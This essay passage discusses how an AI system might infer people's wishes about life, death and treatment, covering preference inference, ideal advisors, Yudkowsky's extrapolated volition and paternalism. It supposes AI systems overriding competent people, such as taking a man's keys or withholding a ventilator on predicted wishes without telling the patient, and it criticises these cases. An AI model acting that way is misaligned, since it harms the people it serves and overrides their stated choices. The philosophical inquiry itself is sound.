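A system that accepted the first description would leave him alone. A system that accepted the second would try to get him to wear a helmet. Under the third, he would be better off dead by his own standards but keeps failing to act on this, so a system that accepted it and tried to give him what he wants might kill him.

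Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, published at NeurIPS in 2018, that this kind of ambiguity affects every attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, such as one that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless.

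Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. A programmer can turn a description of Leo into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of his values and another in the planner to cancel it. That takes hardly any extra code, so the explanation that Leo wants to live and the explanation that he wants to die are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as that Leo wants to do whatever he does and never makes a mistake.

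The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is short. The claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, based on the argument that a sensible explanation must record how strongly each bias affects each decision, and much of that information isn't in the behaviour.

Better prediction makes no difference, because the result already assumes that the system knows what the person would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares these "prediction-identical" preferences to physical theories that make all the same predictions. A physicist can use either theory and get the same answers, but what a system does on Leo's behalf depends on which values it assigns him.

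### Assumptions that break the tie

Hardly anyone would believe the third description of Leo. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as choosing sensibly. One of them is that people mostly pursue what they value, which rules out the perverse Leo. This assumption comes from our ordinary understanding of people, and a programmer could build it in without much controversy.

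It is much harder to tell whether Leo cares little about living or misjudges the risk. Someone could tell him the real odds and see whether he buys a helmet, which would help if we assume that he believes the figure and acts on what he believes. He may also say that he is terrified of dying, and that is some evidence if he is sincere, but a system that relies on his sincerity is again using what people say instead of what they choose.

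Psychology is another source. A large body of research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant rate. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β wherever biases are likely to distort a judgement, so that the judgement counts for less. But a psychologist needs some idea of what Leo was trying to achieve before calling his rides biased, and that is what the system was meant to infer.

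Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no such model of human choice will be exactly right. They cite experiments in which wrong assumptions about how people choose led to large errors about what people wanted, though the errors shrank as the assumptions improved. Imperfect assumptions can therefore still be useful, and Skalse and Abate try to work out mathematically how imperfect they can be before the conclusions become dangerous. The margin for error is surely smaller when the conclusion is that someone doesn't mind dying.

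A system might also try to learn what a person wants by examining how her mind works. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident manner that his hand is better. The two aims are exact opposites, but in this situation both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to check whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. With a human Alice, they would first have to work out which patterns in her brain represent winning, and that requires further assumptions.

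The system's conclusions depend on who supplies its assumptions. One study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and others found that people change their minds about which choices are rational. One team of designers might consider riding without a helmet reckless, while another might consider it a reasonable pleasure. Once a system treats Leo's rides as errors, it can predict that controlling his choices would better serve the values it attributes to him, so it has a reason to take his keys.

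### Is there a rational person inside?

Suppose the system decides that Leo misjudges the risk, and corrects for it. The result is supposed to be what he really wanted all along. Economists do something similar, called preference purification, when they treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Infante and colleagues object that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that nobody has explained how this inner agent thinks, or why its preferences should be complete and consistent.

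In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently. If he had unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control but were otherwise the same, the display might still influence him. He would know exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those reasons didn't settle which was better, he would make no error by taking the one at the front, and he would have no hidden preference between them for anyone to uncover.

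The same problem arises in medicine. Economists have proposed a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about health risks. The doctor would fit a psychological model to the answers, then replace the parts that depart from expected utility theory with "unbiased" values. Infante and colleagues reply that the departures needn't be errors. A patient may care more about going from a 99% chance of survival to certainty than from 10% to 11%, while knowing that both are gains of one point. They accept tidying the data to make a decision possible, but object to the claim that the tidied version was in the patient's mind all along. An AI system could make the same adjustments and present the result as what the patient truly wants, which would give the result far more authority than the data support.

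Some purification is harmless. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has made a mistake, and the man with the glass of bleach has made a worse one. They also conceded, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their main targets, does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent, by taking rationality to be a matter of structure instead of a process of reasoning. That removes the implausible psychology. But several consistent sets of preferences may fit a person's choices equally well, and consistency alone won't show which set is hers. (Asking what she would want on reflection is a further proposal, with difficulties of its own.)

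### Maria's skipped year

Maria's missed treatments look like strong evidence that she doesn't want treatment. Suppose her appointments were monthly, and the system compares two hypotheses like those about Ben: a session is worth one unit more to her than staying at home, or one unit less. With β = 1, each missed session multiplies the odds that she doesn't want the treatment by about 2.7, so twelve missed sessions bring the odds to about 163,000 to 1.

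Those odds are far too high, because the calculation treats each month as a fresh decision. If the first session made her violently sick, that could explain every later decision. The system could also be wrong about her options. Skalse and Abate mention research showing that mistakes about which options a person had can lead to catastrophic errors about what she wanted. If Maria could choose only between this drug and nothing, her choices show at most that this drug wasn't worth it to her. They don't show that she has stopped wanting to live, and they are even weaker evidence of whether she would want a ventilator, which she has never had the chance to accept or refuse.

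Her absences over the year are as ambiguous as Leo's rides, so they don't justify discounting her statement that she wants to live, or leaning towards withholding the ventilator. Someone who always puts conduct before words would do both. The sensible response is to change her options and see what she does. Her doctors could offer a gentler drug, or treatment at home. If she accepts, the problem was probably the clinic or the side effects. If she refuses that too, someone should ask her why.

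If Maria stops breathing before anyone has asked her, the doctors should still go by her words and connect her to the ventilator. Her instruction about predictions also supports this. If a system inferred what she wants from her appointments, she could fairly object that it was doing what she had told it not to do, even if it classified the result as a finding about her present values and not strictly a prediction. It would still be using the same kind of model.

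## Doing what people would want on reflection

A person's words and choices can share the same mistake. The man who mistook bleach for water would both ask for the glass and drink from it, so a system could not detect his mistake by comparing what he says with what he does. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. The wish disappears, and hardly anyone would call that a change for the worse.

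Perhaps a system should give people what they would want if they knew more and thought carefully. This approach is appealing for wishes about death, since people often form them in pain or fear, with little idea of what a treatment involves. It also makes the most use of a detailed model of the person, because the system has to infer what a better-informed patient would say, which nobody can observe.

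### Railton's ideal advisor

A simple version of the idea is that something is good for a person if she would want it when fully informed. But a fully informed person has different needs. Suppose a woman finds a lump in her breast and wants a biopsy. An informed version of her already knows whether she has cancer, so she has no use for a biopsy, even though it is still good for the actual woman.

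The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by making the informed version an advisor. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the main passage. We start with an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete knowledge of his own mind, body, history and circumstances, and of the laws of nature. He is now A+, who never picks the wrong means to his ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. The woman's A+ knows that the actual woman can't tell what the lump is, so she recommends the biopsy. Rosati calls such theories Ideal Advisor theories in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995).

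Railton's account is about what is good for A and leaves open what other people may do to him. If A refuses a feeding tube that A+ wants him to accept, a surgeon can't treat the opinion of A+ as A's consent. Someone who wants a machine to act on the verdict of A+ therefore also needs to argue that A+ has A's authority as well as better judgement.

### Does the advisor's verdict make something good?

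Suppose A+ says that A should have an operation. Either his saying so makes the operation good for A, or A+ has noticed that it was good already. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) compares this to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them.

Whether A+ recognizes what is good for A or determines it matters to anyone designing a machine. If A+ only recognizes it, his verdict is evidence, and a system with better evidence could ignore both him and A. If his verdict determines what is good for A, no evidence could be better than the verdict itself, but whoever decides what to add to A to make A+ then has a great deal of power over what counts as good for A.

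Railton's position is hard to classify. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, reads him as holding that a person's good consists of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, but Railton identifies those facts by asking what an imaginary person would want.

David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that philosophers who think desires make things good have no reason to idealise those desires. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a new battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Likewise, Enoch asked why anyone should correct a patient's desires first if those desires make things good for her. He made an exception for philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea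 of value.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream you like best would vary the order of the flavours and have you clean your palate between them, so that leftover toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The tester needs no view about which flavour you ought to prefer. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

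Sobel's reply seems right about ice cream, and it applies to many medical choices. A patient can find out what it is like to live with a feeding tube, and her wishes are more worth following once she has. But the reply applies to only one side of a choice between living and dying. There is nothing it is like to be dead, so A+ can't have a more vivid idea of being dead than A does. A+ can know much more about the life A would miss, but information alone may not settle how much A should mind missing it.

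### Extrapolated volition as a procedure

Railton describes an advisor without explaining how to build one. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is closer to a recipe, although Yudkowsky admits that the central step is "something complicated". The two also have different purposes, as a post on the forum LessWrong points out, co-written by a user called crazy88. Railton has to define a person's good correctly in every case. Extrapolated volition is meant to help an AI estimate what is good for people, so it could be useful without being perfect. (That is less comforting when the estimate decides whether someone lives.)

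In the easiest case, Fred asks for box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would be so like the actual Fred that we say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that we have extrapolated. Yudkowsky describes the problem with giving him box A in four ways: Fred will be disappointed, he will later wish he had chosen box B, he wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he would have chosen box B if he had known the diamond was there.

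Suppose instead that box A contains a bomb. Fred opens it and dies, so he never regrets his choice, but he still wanted the diamond and would have chosen B had he known what the boxes held. Extrapolation counts objections in advance. As Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". It can therefore count an objection that the person won't survive to make, which is the best argument for using it with wishes about death.

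Most cases involve more than one false belief. Nadia, a hypothetical 70-year-old with cancer, asks for a new drug because she wants to live. A system that extrapolated her wish might go through five steps.

1. Model the person. The system builds a model of Nadia that predicts her decisions, including her decision to ask for the drug.
2. Separate her values from her beliefs. According to the model, she values being at home and living to see her grandchild, who is due in four months. She believes the drug gives her the best chance of both.
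3. Substitute true beliefs. In trials, the drug added no time on average, and most patients who took it spent those months in hospital.
4. Run her reasoning for longer. After a simulated week of thought, the model of Nadia realises that she asked for the drug mainly because her son couldn't bear her to stop treatment.
5. Compare the outcomes. The system repeats the exercise with different starting moods and different trains of thought. In 19 runs out of 20, she turns down the drug and asks for care at home.

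Nadia wants to live as much at the end as she did at the start, and the system has only found a better way for her to stay alive. But the second step is weak, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even complete knowledge of what Nadia would do can't determine which parts of her decision are values and which are mistakes. The system must get that division from somewhere else.

The fourth step can change her values as well as her plans. Yudkowsky wants it to, at least when people wish they were different. In one of his examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

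The same reasoning could weaken a wish to live. Suppose Nadia is ashamed of how much she fears death and wishes she were calmer. A system that extrapolated a calmer Nadia might find that she fought less hard to stay alive. It would have to judge whether her fear distorted what she cared about, as Fred's hatred did, or was part of caring about her life.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

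Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If Nadia turns down the drug in 19 of 20 runs, there is little spread. If she wants doctors to restart her heart in ten runs and let her die in the other ten, there is a lot, and the system has no answer to act on. Yudkowsky advises leaving options open in such cases until people decide. For someone who may want to live, that means keeping her alive, since she can't decide once she is dead.

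A wish is muddled when it contradicts itself. Nadia's would be muddled if she begged to stop treatment whenever she was having it and to restart it whenever she wasn't. A more accurate model of her mind wouldn't help, because the conflict is in her own wishes.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. Her actual decision has no distance. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained, as Nadia might after ten minutes with a nurse who knew the drug. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. For example, two years of philosophy might persuade Nadia of Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible. A vastly more intelligent Nadia might stop caring whether any individual survives, for reasons no human could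 understand.

An extrapolation can have little spread and still be distant. Every run might reach the same conclusion, and Nadia might be unable to understand it. This combination is dangerous for someone who wants to live, because the system could be confident that she should die and she could not argue with its reasons.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal requires more for a "yes" than for a "no". He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. A mistaken "no" tends to do less harm than a mistaken "yes", because preventing one narrow outcome leaves nearly everything else possible, while bringing about one particular outcome rules out nearly everything else.

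Under this rule, a system should listen if a distant version of Nadia pleads for her life, even if her reasons make no sense to anyone now. It should demand far more evidence before acting on a distant version's recommendation to end her life. The rule is harder to apply to life support, because "don't put a tube down my throat" is also a "no". But the reason for the rule is that death closes every other option, and doctors can remove a tube. So a system that is unsure should favour starting treatment, although this doesn't justify continuing for years against a clear refusal.

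Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule in the same paper. He worried that requiring too much agreement in the first version of the system would make that version too hard to replace with something better. He came to think that people might choose the rule for the world they end up living in, but that it might not belong in the starting design. Anyone who wants to stop a machine from killing people based on a prediction would have to add that protection deliberately.

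### One advisor or many

In 1994, David Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisors, which crazy88 and a co-author apply to extrapolated volition. One is that there would be too many voices, because people's outlooks change. A fully informed Nadia at 40 and a fully informed Nadia at 70 may give different advice. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other.

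Two more objections assume that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent years climbing mountains may be a poor judge of a quiet life in a wheelchair. To judge both lives fairly, an advisor would have to live one, forget it, live the other, and then recover all her memories. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering the quiet life, alongside memories of mountains, may be nothing like living it. He also thinks the process might drive the advisor mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but anyone who could may be too unlike Nadia to speak for her.

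The LessWrong post responds by proposing a parliament, an idea it takes from Bostrom. The system simulates several versions of Nadia, which start from different times and develop along different paths, and they vote on decisions and trade votes. This combines their views without requiring anyone to live several lives and forget them. But no member will have lived every life she votes on. Whoever appoints the members must also choose carefully, because Nadia may have lost her mind on some paths.

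Another problem is that a parliament voting on survival may lean towards treatment simply because of who is left to vote. A path on which Nadia refused treatment and died at 70 has no 75-year-old version of her to take part. A six-to-four vote is a sensible way to settle which city she should live in, but it is a terrible reason to end her life if the actual Nadia wants to go on living.

### Better off dead

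Sobel's last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to live. An ideal advisor has enjoyed knowledge and powers far beyond any human's. He may see the actual person's life as we would see our own after an accident that caused severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Sobel worries that the advisor will recommend death to someone whose life is going well, just because it is so much worse than the advisor's own. Death is sometimes in a person's interests, and Sobel doesn't deny that an advisor could be right to recommend it.

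An obvious reply is that the advisor should recommend improvement instead. If Nadia's life looks so poor to him because she is ignorant, he should want her to learn more. Some defenders of extrapolation add that improvement must be possible, because whoever made the advisor has already improved one version of her and can do the same for the original.

But adding knowledge to a model is much easier than curing a body, so a system could work out exactly what a better-informed Nadia would say and still have no treatment for her cancer. Her advisor must then choose between her life as it is and death, the choice that worried Sobel. The reply also fails if she doesn't want to be improved. Suppose the advisor ranks a greatly enhanced Nadia first, death second and her present life third. If she refuses the enhancement and the system respects that, death is the advisor's highest-ranked remaining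 option.

A better reply is that the advisor has measured badly. According to prospect theory, an influential account of how people judge risks, we see outcomes as gains or losses relative to our current situation, and a loss feels roughly twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. Suppose a year of Nadia's life is worth 30 to her, a year of the advisor's life is worth 100 to him, and a year of being dead is worth 0. For him, living her life would be a loss of 70, which feels like −140. If he scores death as 0, because nobody will be there to feel it, he will prefer death to living her life.

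The advisor's mistake is to measure Nadia's life from his own position and death from zero. Her life is better than death if he measures both from the same point. From his position, death is a loss of 100, which feels like −200, and her life is better than that. From zero, her life is worth 30 and death is worth 0. A system could prevent the mistake by making him measure both from the same point and giving him an accurate account of how Nadia experiences her life. This works even if nothing can improve her life, because it removes his reason for preferring death.

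*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* supports the same conclusion from another direction. It argues that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for you, and that what counts is how you feel while leading it. The advisor isn't leading Nadia's life, so his distaste for it tells us nothing about whether it is good for her. (The principle gives less comfort to someone who hates the life she is leading.)

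Neither reply helps if the advisor measures correctly but cares about different things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's objection that we value things as we do in large part because of the limitations we remove from an ideal advisor. Four months with a new grandchild may matter so much to Nadia partly because she has few months left. An advisor who no longer values time in that way might consistently score those months at zero.

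In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a version of the dog with a brain the size of a galaxy. Most of us would find that absurd and would check whether the dog was in pain. Carlsmith then asks what makes humans different. One answer is that humans can reflect on their lives and dogs can't. But that answer only supports consulting reflection that Nadia could recognise as her own, and she might not recognise the reflection of a galaxy-sized mind any more than the dog would.

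### Whether an altered self keeps its authority

Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that a fully informed version of her, acting as her advisor, can want things for her that don't. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must have empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and so will want her to stop. But if the woman has no empathy herself, she may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it.

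Rosati also doubts that the idea of a fully informed advisor makes sense. To choose between a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, the advisor would have to appreciate what each is like to live. But anyone changeable enough to do that might have no settled character on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted. More usefully, he points out that her arguments apply only if the advisor knows everything. They might not count against an advisor who knew only as much as the actual person could know. Rosati herself mentions "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A hospital could create something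 close to those conditions without simulating anyone.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Gerald Beaulieu defends the advisor by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. This defense works when the advisor has changed in ways the person wants to change. For example, a man ashamed of being timid might accept a braver self's opinion on a risky operation. The defense is much less convincing when he never wanted the change, and a change that made the advisor indifferent to his survival would be of that kind. As Noggle says in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, it seems that we must not judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own.

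Rosati doubts that the desires of an imaginary self have authority over an actual person. Murphy compares this to some philosophers' doubt that an agreement between imaginary people can bind real ones. The comparison seems especially apt for consent to die, because if Nadia says no and a simulated, altered Nadia says yes, the system has someone else's consent rather than hers.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what a fully informed version of a person could reasonably want for the actual person is limited by what it could reliably convey to them. A system could adopt this as a rule and act on an ideal advisor's recommendation only if the actual person could come to see the reasons for it. The advisor would then have to explain itself, as a good doctor does. The rule would exclude a recommendation of death that Nadia could never understand.

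### Reflection that leads to different endpoints

Even if Nadia trusts her more reflective self, she might have several possible reflective selves who disagree. Carlsmith points out that the order in which people learn things can change the views they end up with, even if they all eventually learn the same things. Much of real life depends on order in the same way. In his example, a chance meeting with a woman who loves the Stoics leads to you living in Delaware, reading Seneca and making libertarian friends.

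The same could happen to a wish about life support. One version of Nadia reads Seneca first, comes to admire people who leave life calmly, and then sees patients on ventilators as people who couldn't let go. Another version makes friends with some of those patients first, and finds Seneca glib when she reads him. Both end up with the same information, but only one of them wants the ventilator. If a system ran only one simulation, its report of what Nadia "really" wants would depend on the order in which it had shown her things.

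It can also be hard to tell reflection from corruption. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns altruistic readers into egoists. Suppose you are an altruist and know that you would be glad of the change if you read it. You could regard the novel as brainwashing or as a source of insight. If your idealised wishes are what make things good for you, no independent fact can settle which view is right. You would also have to know whether the idealising process should include reading the novel before you could know what your idealised wishes are.

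Carlsmith notes that a person left to choose her own method of reflection can be as torn about methods as about anything else, and can choose one that leads her badly astray. Asking which method an idealised version of her would choose is circular, because we need a method to idealise her. We also can't pick a method just because she would approve of it after using it, since someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

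Extrapolation can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks many methods may agree on some things, and that none of his plausible idealised selves would want him to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks. If every plausible version of Nadia turns down a drug that doesn't work, the choice of method hardly matters. One reader of his essay suggested idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next, and Carlsmith called this reasonable. It should work well for obvious mistakes, but the same reader expected hard questions about which kind of idealisation is best to return once those were corrected.

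Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisors he may consult or ignore. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he writes. When a friend was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. By the same reasoning, Nadia could reject an idealised self who wanted her dead. But a system that acted on that self's advice without telling her would deny her the chance to reject it.

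### Extrapolating everyone's wishes together

Yudkowsky designed extrapolated volition for an extremely powerful AI, not for decisions about individual patients. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, including how people would influence each other as they learned, and act where the results agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. If one person's wishes are hard to extrapolate, so are everyone's, and the LessWrong post warns that the objections to ideal advisors may also apply to the collective version.

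Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60%. He also thought it should be easier to block agreement than to create it. This would often protect people who want to live, since that wish tends to be strong and clear. Anna, whose death would satisfy twenty other people, would be safer than under a simple sum of wishes, but enough strong and settled opposition could still outweigh her wish to live.

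Yudkowsky argues against extrapolating each person's wishes separately instead of collectively. A collective system could later decide to leave individuals alone, he says, but a system of separate wishes could never revise the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He also worries about infants and people with Alzheimer's disease. Extrapolated on their own, they might lack the moral and social complexity to want what most of us would consider rescue, but a collective system could still save them.

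A system that can rescue an infant could also overrule an adult. Suppose nearly everyone would agree, after centuries of reflection, that nobody should live past 150, and the system stops treating ageing at that age. The extrapolated wishes of the majority would then override those of a 149-year-old woman who wants to keep living, even if no living person yet agreed with the majority. Yudkowsky himself mentions compulsory uploading as something that might happen in the future. He saw the danger of overruling people in this way. When a correspondent asked about rights that should hold whatever anyone thinks, he guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would include a bill of rights. But he refused to write one into the starting design, because he thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world.

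Yudkowsky instead considered a safeguard called a Last Judge, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and can approve or veto it but not change it. He wasn't sure the design would need a judge, and warned that setting one up safely would be difficult. He also expected even a good future to horrify us. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by the year 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge might therefore feel the same horror at either a moral disaster or moral progress.

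A Last Judge would also give little protection to a single dissenter. Suppose the judge sees a future without war or disease in which one woman dies at 150, begging for more time. The judge can only reject that whole future or approve it and let her die. She would be much safer with a veto over her own death, which a designer could add without knowing anything else about what humanity would want.

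### What a more reflective Maria would want

The forecast gives a 90% chance that Maria would decline a ventilator if fully informed. This is the closest thing in her case to an ideal advisor's verdict, and someone who always did what people would want on reflection would take it as a reason to keep her off the ventilator.

While Maria can still answer, the best way to find out what she would want if informed is to inform her and ask, ideally when she is rested and has had time to think. If she declines, her stated and reflective wishes agree. If she accepts, the forecast was probably wrong about her. The system might still predict that another year of thought would change her mind, and a strict believer in reflection would have to take that seriously. But acting on that prediction would mean letting her die because of a guess about a more distant wish, after she had heard the facts and asked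 to live. Yudkowsky would not let a friend overrule her on that basis, and the doubts about altered selves and different endpoints are good reasons not to let a machine do it either.

If she stops breathing before anyone has asked her, the odds do not settle the matter, because one mistake is much worse than the other. Let D be the harm of letting her die when she would have wanted the ventilator, and W the harm of putting her on it when she would have declined. Withholding it does less expected harm only if

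0.1 × D < 0.9 × W,

which means that an unwanted death must be less than nine times as bad as unwanted treatment. If the doctors can remove the ventilator within days, most people would surely put the ratio much higher than nine. If she might spend years on it with no way to get off, W is far larger, and the forecast could justify withholding it.

Maria's instruction not to act on predictions also counts. Extrapolated volition is supposed to respect people's wishes about how a system extrapolates them, and Yudkowsky says the attempt should fail harmlessly if people turn out not to want a machine to predict them. The system should leave her instruction in force until she withdraws it herself, even if it predicts that a better-informed Maria would withdraw it. If such a prediction could cancel the instruction, the instruction wouldn't protect her. So the doctors should connect her to the ventilator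 and, as soon as she can answer, ask whether she wants to stay on it.

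## Overriding wishes about death for a person's own good

Following someone's words, choices or reflective wishes gives her what she wants, in some sense. A paternalist thinks her good can sometimes matter more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines paternalism as interfering with someone against their will, on the grounds that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. Parents do this constantly, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg notes in *Legal Paternalism* that they can defend it by saying "daddy knows best". A machine with a detailed model of a patient and more medical knowledge than her doctors might have a better claim to know best than most parents do.

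A paternalistic system could keep alive someone who wants to die, or kill someone who wants to live. Keeping a person alive is much easier to defend, largely because it is easier to reverse.

### Mill's bridge

The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". Like the man who mistook bleach for water, he is wrong about a fact, and stopping him gives him what he wants.

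Mill limits the example to a bridge that is certain to collapse. If it is merely dangerous, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Other people should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think. A predictive system almost always identifies risks rather than certainties, so Mill's rule would usually allow it only to give warnings. If an operation has a 30% chance of killing a patient, the system should tell her so but not cancel the operation.

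Suppose a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soft paternalist would hold him back until someone could find out whether he knew of the danger. If he knew and still wanted to cross, even in order to die, they would let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

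Feinberg defended the soft version. His rule, which Arneson (1980) quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism*, lets the state prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it must intervene temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. He argued that a choice someone makes involuntarily is no more his own than a choice another person makes for him, so we may protect him from both.

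Threats, mistakes about important facts, bad reasoning, haste, and emotions that prevent clear thought can all make a choice less voluntary. Few choices are free of all of these, so Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough. The standard is higher when the possible harm is larger or can't be undone, so a choice to die has to meet the highest standard.

That standard can easily become impossible to meet. Most people who are dying are in pain, frightened or exhausted, and if any of these disqualified them, few of them could refuse treatment. Soft paternalism would then have much the same results as hard paternalism. A sick person must be able to meet the standard by understanding what will happen, being free from pressure, and having had time to think.

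A patient shouldn't have to show that she is calm and well informed before a machine will let her live, because a wish to go on living leaves every other option open.

### The case for hard paternalism

Feinberg thought that a man's life "belongs to him and to no one else". The philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, replies that rights protect interests, and that an interference can damage an interest a lot or hardly at all. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates how everyone must live both interfere with self-determination, but the seat-belt law barely limits it. Arneson thinks it is fanatical to reject a slight interference on principle when it would bring someone an enormous benefit.

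One of Arneson's examples is a law that makes people wear bright red clothing in the woods during hunting season. Feinberg would look for a justification that isn't paternalistic: some walkers don't know the danger, hospitals have to treat the wounded, and hunters suffer when they shoot someone by accident. Arneson removes these justifications by supposing that every walker knows and enjoys the risk, insurance covers all the costs, and the hunters feel no guilt. He still finds the law obviously sensible because it keeps the walkers from being shot. He adds that people differ greatly in how well they choose, through no fault of their own, and that an absolute right to choose looks more attractive when we forget this.

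A reader might find nothing wrong with the red clothing and still doubt that Arneson's argument applies to wishes about death. The argument works best when the interference is small. Making someone wait a few days before an irreversible decision may be small enough. But keeping a competent patient alive for years after she has asked doctors to stop controls everything that happens to her for the rest of her life, which is much closer to the theocracy than to the seat belt.

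Mill's argument against slavery contracts does not support overriding a person's wish to die. He held that nobody should enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, since the principle of freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free". Death also ends a person's freedom, but Mill objected to slavery because the slave goes on living in a condition he can't leave, where his staying no longer shows that he accepts it. Death leaves nobody in that condition. A patient on life support that she keeps asking doctors to remove is much more like the slave.

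Michael Cholbi, in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, defends a view between soft and hard paternalism. He would let others interfere only to serve ends that the person has rationally chosen for herself, and only when something such as a mental disorder or weakness of will has distorted her reasoning about how to reach them. They could not interfere just because she made a bad decision while thinking clearly. The interference must also be justifiable to the actual person, not an idealised or future version of her. On this view, an AI system couldn't choose her ends for her, even if it knew better than she did how to achieve them.

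Cholbi acknowledges a limit to his view. Some people who want to die no longer have any ends, a condition he calls suicidal nihilism, so interfering can't be justified as serving their ends. They would be like Elina Makropulos, who had run out of categorical desires. Cholbi says interfering with them would require a bias in favour of life for its own sake. But someone who sees no point in anything may be severely depressed, and a soft paternalist could intervene for long enough to find out and offer treatment.

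### How long to delay

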